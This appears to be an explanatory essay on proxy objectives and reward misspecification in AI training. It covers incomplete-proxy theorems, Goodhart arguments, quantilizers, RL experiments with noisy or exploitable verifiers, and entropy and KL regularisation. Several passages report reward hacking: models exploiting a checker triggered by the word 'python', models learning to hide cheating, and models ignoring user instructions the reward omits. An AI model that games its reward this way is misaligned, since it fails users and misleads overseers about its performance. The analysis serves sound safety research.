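In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize the worry about missing components as a theorem. In their model, a state of the world is a list of values for L attributes that people care about. True utility is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if its cost, which is also continuous and increasing in every attribute, stays within a limit. Each attribute has a minimum value.

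The proxy increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. A robot starts from some initial state and raises the proxy, eventually getting as close as possible to the highest feasible score, and the rest of its behaviour doesn't matter.

If the robot's path settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

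One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose no attribute can be negative, the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the proxy is revenue plus engagement.

| State | Proxy score | True utility |
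|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility can rise together, because the site began with too little revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, every gain in the proxy reduces true utility, which ends up lower than it started.

The damage here is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Then for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or less if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

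The feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it counts, which increases the proxy score. The state with the highest proxy score overall therefore has utility below u.

Compactness normally helps an optimiser. K-sup-compactness, the condition for unbounded option sets, imposed a similar requirement on options that score above a given level, and it kept the best choice stable. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, however, compactness means that any state far enough out is either infeasible or has very low true utility, and an incomplete proxy drives the robot far out. They also prove that, conversely, if the condition fails, a robot could push some incomplete proxy as high as possible while true utility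 keeps returning to some fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed amount, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. For example, let there be two attributes a and b with a + b ≤ 0, and let true utility be −e^(−a) − e^(−b). The best state is (0, 0), with a utility of −2. A proxy that counts only a drives b to its floor:

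| Floor for both attributes | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −1) | −3.1 |
| −5 | (5, −5) | −148 |
| −10 | (10, −10) | −22,026 |

These losses are consistent with the 2ε bound, because leaving out an attribute is a large change in the uniform sense. With a floor of −10, the missing term −e^(−b) varies between about −22,026 and 0. Adding a constant to the proxy can at best halve the largest error, to ε of about 11,013. The bound is then about 22,026, and the actual loss is 22,024.

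More generally, if true utility is a sum of terms and the term for an omitted attribute varies by at most R, then optimizing without that term lowers the true utility achieved by at most R. Grace is right that omission is a different kind of error from slight inaccuracy, but how bad it is depends on the attribute, and the loss is small if the attribute's term can vary only a little.

The theorem also assumes that the robot may change the omitted attributes and that its proxy stays the same. If the robot keeps the omitted attributes constant and the proxy scores the others correctly given those values, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is difficult to get a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that people keep revising the proxy as the state of the world changes.

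### A wrong weight or a missing one?

How much an error costs also depends on whether one good thing can make up for a lack of another. Suppose a relief agency has a plane that carries 100 tonnes. On one flight it carries rice and wheat, which can substitute for each other, and the true score is

0.6 × rice + 0.4 × wheat.

On another flight it carries food and water. Neither is any use without the other, and the true score is

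food^0.6 × water^0.4.

In each case, a planner fills the plane by maximising a formula of the right form, but possibly with the wrong weights.

| Weights in the proxy | Rice and wheat | True score | Food and water | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (correct) | 100 and 0 | 60 | 60 and 40 | 51.0 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 100 and 0 | 60 | 55 and 45 | 50.8 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 60 | 100 and 0 | 0 |
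| 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 100 | 40 | 0 and 100 | 0 |

With slightly wrong weights, the planner loses nothing on the first flight and about half a percent on the second. Leaving out a component reduces the score by at most a third when the goods are substitutes, but to zero when they are not. The planner who forgets water loses 51 points, so by the 2ε bound, any proxy that leads to this plane-load must be wrong by at least 25.5 points on some option.

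Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because the things he leaves out seem hard to replace with more of something else. For example, it isn't obvious that any amount of pleasure makes up for a future without any variety. The same omissions will seem much less alarming to someone who thinks of values as a sum, in which more of one thing compensates for less of another.

But including every component is not enough. Suppose the planner counts both food and water, with the correct weights, but adds them up as if one could replace the other. The proxy 0.6 × food + 0.4 × water increases with both goods, yet it is highest with 100 tonnes of food and no water, which has a true score of 0.

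In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when it is harmful to maximise a simplified measure, such as test scores in place of education or step counts in place of health. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but too narrow, because a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than the goal it stands for. The planner's sum is a proxy of this kind.

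Cross and colleagues consider a bounded set of feasible combinations of attributes, and call a combination *efficient* if no attribute can rise without another falling. (They include combinations on the boundary of the set.) They prove that some proxy that increases with every attribute drives true utility down to a level η or below if and only if some efficient combination has a true utility of at most η. In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody is efficient, since any improvement in the food would mean fewer meals. The agent will choose this if its proxy puts enough weight on the number of meals.

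Such a proxy at least never picks a state in which every attribute could be higher. Its trade-offs may have to be far from the human ones to do serious harm. For the relief plane, changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the score for food and water only from 51 to 50. Small errors in the weights are therefore safe if the formula is right. Whether a trained system gets the formula right for unfamiliar combinations again depends on how well it generalises.

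### Must strong optimisation defeat an imperfect goal?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the gap between the intended goal and a trained model's actual behaviour cannot be zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Training never yields a model that satisfies its objective perfectly, because the model can represent only some functions, it learns from finite data, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best settings. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developer wanted.

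The loss can be small even when the gap is not zero, so the argument needs more than a nonzero gap. Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the tails of two distributions, that is, how quickly extreme values become rare. The result depends on whether extreme errors are rarer than extremely good options.

Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that there are a million options and that true scores and errors are independent with the same standard deviation σ. If true scores have the heavy tail and errors are normal, the best option scores about 155σ above average, and the expected loss from maximising the proxy is at most 4.9σ. If true scores are normal and errors have the heavy tail, the option with the highest proxy score usually ranks first because of a huge error. Its true score is then close to average, so the search achieves almost nothing.

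With independent errors, however, the option with the highest proxy score is never worse on average than a random one, because a higher true score can only improve an option's chances of being chosen. The proxy does worse than random only if its largest overestimates fall on options with low true scores. This happens when an incomplete proxy rewards a system for using up something the proxy leaves out.

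Maier and colleagues think that this harmful case is the plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences have many dimensions, the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves unconstrained, and nobody can measure the tails in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Uncertainty about the tails is a good reason for caution but weaker evidence that the tails are bad. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and the argument that a learned goal resembles the harmful ones is informal.

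Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent about human preferences to make it safe. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. Its designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between what an ignorant agent achieves by acting aimlessly and what a capable agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary goal. If W is the value of maximising an arbitrary goal, with negative rewards counted as zero, the proxy must contain at least

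(1/p) × [V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W))]

bits of information about the true objective. Here p is an upper limit on how likely a capable agent is to succeed in producing any particular outcome, averaged over environments. For instance, if V = 0.5, W = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 2.3 trillion. The factor 1/p appears because most of the good outcomes a designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify a great many of them.

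The theorem depends on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Knowing that one outcome is good then gives no information about an almost identical outcome, so the proxy can't generalise from one to the other. Human preferences aren't independent in this way, since a person who likes a city with a park probably also likes the same city with one more tree. The theorem is still useful for showing what happens without generalisation, but it doesn't establish how many bits a designer needs when similar outcomes have similar values, which is the case the continuity argument depends on.

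### Systems that don't maximise exactly

All these arguments concern systems that push their proxy close to its maximum. Grace objects that no physical system can do this in general, since finding the best of all possible actions takes far too much computation. Real systems are at best "pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. For example, a program made of a huge number of reflexes could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier.

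Inexact maximisation can make a large difference when the proxy is wrong about only a few options, as with the earlier spike of width one millionth. One inexact method is to pick at random from the options with the highest proxy scores. Cross and colleagues recommend systems that do this, known as *quantilizers*, as an alternative to maximisers.

| Share of options it picks from | Expected true score |
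|---|---|
| Top tenth | 0.95 |
| Top hundredth | 0.995 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Top 1 in 10,000,000 | 0 |

Being more selective improves the result at first, but ruins it once most of the selected options lie in the spike. A system can do harm without being an exact maximiser, but only if it is selective enough to find the errors. Marklund and colleagues prove something similar in their model. Under a mild condition, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still improve on aimless behaviour, as long as a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour.

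If a proxy has many errors, or is wrong over large regions, even weak optimisation will find them. The recommendation site, for example, sacrificed diversity and well-being with only an ordinary search. Inexact optimisation therefore protects much better against rare errors than against a proxy that leaves out something important.

Grace also doubts that companies will want systems close to exact maximisation. If such systems go badly wrong whenever their goals are slightly off, they will disappoint their users in small ways long before they threaten anyone else, and users will prefer systems that maximise less strictly. But Grace adds that this incentive covers only the harm users suffer, so companies may still build more agentic systems than is good for everyone. Maier and colleagues observe that the leading laboratories are pursuing increasingly agentic systems.

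It is also uncertain how far a trained model maximises anything. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it no longer explicitly optimises anything. It might still behave as if it were pursuing a goal, and they leave open under what conditions it would be safe.

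## Do trained language models show such jumps, and can smoothing prevent them?

*The Policy Cliff* applies Berge's theorem to language models trained with reinforcement learning. During this training, the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The paper argues that a tiny change in the reward can abruptly change a model's behaviour, because many responses tie for best.

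### From rewards to policies

The paper treats writing as a series of choices. At each step, the situation is the text so far, and the options are the tokens that could come next. The parameter is the reward function. The vocabulary is finite, so the option set is compact.

The *value* of a token is the highest total discounted reward attainable after writing it. As with any action, changing each reward by at most ε changes this value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so by Berge's theorem the set of best tokens is upper hemicontinuous. A best token stays best if its value exceeds that of every other token by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001.

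Suppose tokens a and b tie for best, so neither has a lead. The paper raises the value of b by a small amount δ, leaves the values of the other tied tokens unchanged, and works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. (The reward for a token is its value minus γ times the best value at the next step.) This reward function differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)δ, but b is now the only best token, so a policy that had picked a must switch to b to stay optimal. Spreading the probability evenly over m tied tokens doesn't prevent the jump, because the share on the other tokens, (m − 1)/m, must still move to b. For ten tied tokens, that share is 90%.

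When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, many choices tie. For a model that never made mistakes, nearly every first word would be equally good, because a correct answer could still follow it. Discounting breaks some of these ties. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer that comes 100 tokens later is worth only 37% as much. Real models make mistakes, and make more of them after some openings than others, so the success rates compared in training seldom tie exactly, although they may be close.

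### A slightly altered reward model

The paper also reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that handles images as well as text. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and a separate reward model scored the responses to each type. Two training runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models performed very differently on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data. A third run used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its results also differed a lot from those of the run with the original reward models and all the prompts.

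This is weak evidence for a jump, because the paper doesn't measure how much the modification changed the rewards. A modification that looks slight may change some scores a lot, and a large change in reward can alter behaviour without any tie. Two runs also can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous response. That would take a series of runs with smaller and smaller changes.

Removing prompts changes the reward only indirectly. The paper models the trained system as maximising a weighted average of the three rewards, with weights that depend on the text so far. Removing ambiguous prompts might shift those weights, but the paper's theorems assume they stay fixed.

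Chance is another possible explanation. Training samples responses at random, so two runs with the same reward end differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between such runs, and calculates that confirming a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs and a 2-point improvement about 99. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found much less variation on coding problems, with a standard deviation of at most about half a point for a larger model and one point for a smaller one. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, which is about 7 points in the first study and at most about 1.4 in the second. Chance could therefore easily produce a 5-point difference in the first study but would be unlikely to in the second. *The Policy Cliff* doesn't report the variation between its own runs, but it does report that two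 different training programs gave comparable results.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses a better design. Its runs share the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in the reward. One run receives random rewards, which shows how much training alone changes a model.

Noise and ties partly overlap as explanations. *The Policy Cliff* suggests that ties also make a policy sensitive to the randomness of training. If so, repeated runs with identical rewards should differ a lot too. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a systematic quantitative test of its predictions. It also interprets as jumps published cases in which models learned to hide their cheating, but the size of the reward change is unknown in those cases too.

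### Reasoning training and ignored instructions

*The Policy Cliff* reproduces measurements by Fu and colleagues (2025) of four models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The tests were mathematics problems with added instructions about matters such as format, length or language.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses that followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
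| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.2% → 14.6% | 10.0% → 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6% → 28.4% | 16.0% → 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.9% → 24.9% | 9.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 32.6% | 9.8% → 7.9% |

The paper attributes this to the reward leaving out the instructions. It proves that a policy can be optimal for such a reward and still fall short on the full objective. This happens if the policy reaches a situation where a tied action would do better on the omitted part than the policy does on average.

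The figures fit this account, but they don't show a jump, since nobody made a small change to a reward. They may not even show a tie, because an instruction such as a length limit can make the correct answer harder to reach, and a reward for correctness alone then favours ignoring the instruction.

### Changing the reward in steps

Some experiments from 2026 come closer to a test, because they change a reward by known amounts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs, and deliberately corrupted the checker's verdicts. Let J be the share of correct programs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If the model writes a correct program with probability x, its expected reward is

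(share of wrong programs accepted) + Jx.

Apart from the constant, this is the running example θx, with J in place of θ and x between 0 and 1. An exact maximiser would always be right if J is positive and always wrong if J is negative. The trained model did the following, averaged over five runs per row:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
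| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy was 12.8% before training. It collapsed when J was slightly negative, but rose only gradually as J increased from zero. Rad and colleagues attribute the gradual rise to differences in training speed. In their mathematical model of training, every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but a smaller J takes longer. Their runs were too short to confirm this.

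In this experiment, the expected accuracy after a fixed number of steps can't jump in the strict sense, because it is a polynomial in the two error rates and therefore continuous. It is the sum of the accuracies from every possible course of training, each weighted by the probability of that course, which is itself a polynomial in the error rates. But each run grades roughly 160,000 programs, so the polynomial can be extremely steep.

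Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the larger Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. With probability p, they inverted all the test results for a whole group of responses to the same problem. An exact maximiser would switch from right to wrong answers at p = 50%. Without noise, the model scored 89.0% on the tests. It lost less than 1 point for p up to 20%, 2 points at 30%, and much more at 40% and above. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points.

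These were large changes in the reward. At p = 20%, the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8 for a perfect program and rises from 0 to 0.2 for one that fails every test. Accuracy remained high because good programs still had clearly higher expected rewards than bad ones.

The kind of error can matter more than its size. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause a collapse. In one study, the word "python" made the checker accept wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. But in another study, randomly flipping 30% of the rewards made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, although J was still 0.4. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some claims of robustness rest on random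 errors, while checkers used in practice are typically deterministic.

Accuracy also can't reveal a jump from one correct response to another. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained a small model to find a minimal set of features that suffices for a task, using at most 30 checks. The share of exactly minimal answers rose from 53% to 56% after this training, but the model had stopped exploring and used all 30 checks in each of 112 episodes. In a second run with the same reward and settings, but starting from a separately trained copy of the model, the share fell to 6%. Near-ties might explain the change in the first run, but so might chance, since there were only two runs and they went in opposite directions.

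### Rewarding randomness

A quadratic term made the best choice continuous in the running example. *Entropy regularisation* does the same for policies by adding a bonus for randomness. If a policy picks option a with probability π(a), its entropy is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

This is zero if the policy always picks the same option, and ln n if it picks among n options with equal probability. Let Q(a) be the value of option a, and choose π to maximise

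Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π),

where α > 0 sets the strength of the bonus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so Q(a) − α ln π(a) must be the same for every option. Therefore π(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a)/α). This is the *softmax* policy. It is unique because entropy is strictly concave, and it gives tied options equal probabilities.

To see how far this policy can move, suppose no value changes by more than δ. Let v(a) be the change in Q(a), and make the change gradually, at a constant rate over one unit of time. Then π(a) changes at the rate

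π(a)(v(a) − v̄)/α,

where v̄ is the average of v under the current policy. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so it grows no faster than the average of |v(a) − v̄| divided by 2α. Every v(a) lies between −δ and δ, so their standard deviation is at most δ, and the average distance from the mean is no larger than the standard deviation. The policy therefore moves by at most δ/(2α).

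If each reward changes by at most ε, then δ is at most ε/(1 − γ), even when the values include future entropy bonuses. This gives the bound in *The Policy Cliff*,

ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound still allows a reward change of 0.001 to move half of the probability, and an example with two options comes close to this. Suppose the change adds 0.001 to every reward from the first option onwards and subtracts 0.001 from every reward from the second onwards, so their values shift by 0.1 in opposite directions. If the first option starts 0.1 behind, it ends 0.1 ahead, and its probability rises from 27% to 73%.

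If each response gets a single reward at the end and nothing is discounted, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. The distribution over whole responses then moves by at most ε/(2α).

### What the randomness costs

The softmax policy maximizes the sum of reward and entropy bonus, so this sum is at least as large as the reward of the best policy without a bonus. The softmax policy's reward is therefore below that best reward by at most α times its entropy. This loss is at most α ln n for a single choice among n options and α ln n/(1 − γ) over a discounted future. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (ln n ≈ 11.5), α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 115, which is more than the largest possible total reward of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

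The actual loss can also be large. Suppose one token has a value of 1 and the other 99,999 have a value of 0.

| α | Probability of the best token | Bound on the probability moved by value changes of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 99.98% | 10% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 50% |

At α = 0.1, the best token is about 22,000 times as likely as any other, but there are so many others that the policy picks it only 18% of the time. Halving α to 0.05 nearly eliminates the loss in this example, but doubles the bound on how far the policy can move. If the best token led by only 0.5, its probability at α = 0.05 would again be 18%.

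### Staying close to a base model

Most of the 100,000 tokens would be nonsense in any given sentence, and a model that has already learned to write gives them tiny probabilities. Developers therefore often penalise departures from this *base model*. The usual penalty is a constant β times the *KL divergence*,

Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π₀ is the base model's policy. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(a)e^(Q(a)/β), and the same stability bound holds with β in place of α. The loss is at most β ln(1/π₀(a*)), where a* is the best option, because always picking a* would incur a penalty of exactly that size.

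In the example with 100,000 tokens and β = 0.1, the new policy picks the best token 99.96% of the time if the base model gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.2% of the time if the base model gives it one chance in ten million. The penalty therefore avoids most of the harm from random nonsense, but it also makes the new policy unlikely to pick good options to which the base model gives a very low probability.

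A penalty would also smooth the transition at J = 0. For example, if the base model solves a problem 12.8% of the time and β = 0.1, the best policy solves it 5% of the time at J = −0.1, 12.8% at J = 0 and 75% at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments but studied it mathematically. They point out that it can't make a misleading checker useful, because the trained model is still less accurate than the base model whenever J is negative.

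The experiments in *The Policy Cliff* used a base-model penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. If β were 0.001 and each response got one undiscounted reward, the bound would allow a reward change of 0.002 to move all the probability. The large shifts the paper reports are therefore compatible with its theorem about smoothing.

The effective strength of the penalty is harder to state because these experiments normalised the rewards. For each prompt, the training algorithm samples several responses, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this division makes the effective strength of an entropy bonus or a base-model penalty vary as the policy changes. A bound that assumes a fixed α or β is therefore an idealisation of this training.

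### Small rewards that break ties

A developer can also break ties by adding a small bonus for a desirable feature. If the bonus is always between 0 and τ, the chosen option's original score is at most τ below the maximum. *The Policy Cliff* cites Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) as an example. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which a response missed a requested length. Their models learned to follow the requested length and solved more problems than a baseline with a hard token limit.

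The penalty is tiny for one token, but a response that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 in reward. The penalty can therefore outweigh a gain in accuracy, not just break ties. Suppose a response has reached the requested length, and 500 more tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%. The extra accuracy would add 0.05 to the expected reward, but the penalty would reduce it by 0.15, so the model should stop.

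Normalisation can make a small penalty affect training as much as a large one. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, but four miss the requested length by 100 tokens and four by 200. Their rewards are 0.97 and 0.94, which normalisation turns into 1 and −1. If the penalty were a hundred times smaller, the rewards would be 0.9997 and 0.9994, and normalisation would again turn them into about 1 and −1. So when responses are otherwise tied, a very slight flaw in the reward can affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

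Two papers report problems of this kind. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties under this normalisation often cause a sudden, severe drop in both response length and accuracy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that changing the weight of a secondary reward changes when that reward comes to dominate training, but not the final outcome.

### How the remedies handle an omission

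Suppose a user asks for a table, but the reward is 1 for any correct answer, whatever its format, and 0 for a wrong one. The base model gives a correct table 30% of the time, a correct answer in prose 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. A flaw in the reward then adds 0.01 for correct answers in prose.

| Method | Share of prose without the flaw | Share of prose with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
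| Exact maximisation | 40% | 100% |
| Base-model penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 42% |
| Base-model penalty, β = 0.01 | 40% | 64% |
| Random choice from the best tenth of the base model's responses | 40% | 100% |
| Exact maximisation with a bonus of 0.05 for tables | 0% | 0% |
| Exact maximisation with prose forbidden | 0% | 0% |

(The exact maximiser and the random choice from the best tenth split ties in the base model's proportions.)

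The base-model penalty limits the effect of the flaw, especially when β is large, but it does not correct the omission. Even without the flaw, the share of prose is twice that of the base model, because training removes the wrong answers and the reward does not favor tables among those that remain.

A quantiliser that chooses at random from the best tenth of the base model's responses doesn't prevent the jump, because correct prose can fill that whole tenth once it scores slightly higher. But it limits harm, because no response becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model does something disastrous once in a million responses, the quantiliser does it at most once in 100,000, however wrong the reward is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a base-model penalty could let the same response become up to 22,000 times as likely.

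The bonus and the ban solve the problem completely, but only because someone knew that the format mattered and could detect it reliably. A ban can also exclude good responses, and it creates new thresholds. Under a hard length limit, for example, one extra token can rule out a correct answer.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes training a voice assistant with a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty kept training stable, but the first version of the reward gave almost no credit for using tools while the user was still speaking. For one type of request, the share of cases in which the assistant did this fell from 100% to 21%. Adding a reward for this behaviour restored much of it, but not all, because the new reward competed with the others.

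### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty for departing from the base model can fail when the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are relatively likely. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy rewards despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the base model.

This is possible because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare a response was under the base model. Suppose responses with an error above x have probability 1/x³ under the base model and 1/√x under a new policy that otherwise behaves like the base model.

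| Error x | Probability under the base model | Probability under the new policy | Approximate gain in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 |

The gain keeps growing while the penalty shrinks, so no fixed β is large enough to prevent this. In the last row, the new policy behaves exactly like the base model 99.9% of the time, so it is hardly more useful.

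Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty makes the optimal policy as useful as one likes. They tested reward models whose errors seemed to have light tails, but warn that the errors of future sources of reward may not. A maximum length for responses leaves only finitely many of them, so the errors of any given reward model are bounded, but the bound could be far higher than any error seen in tests.
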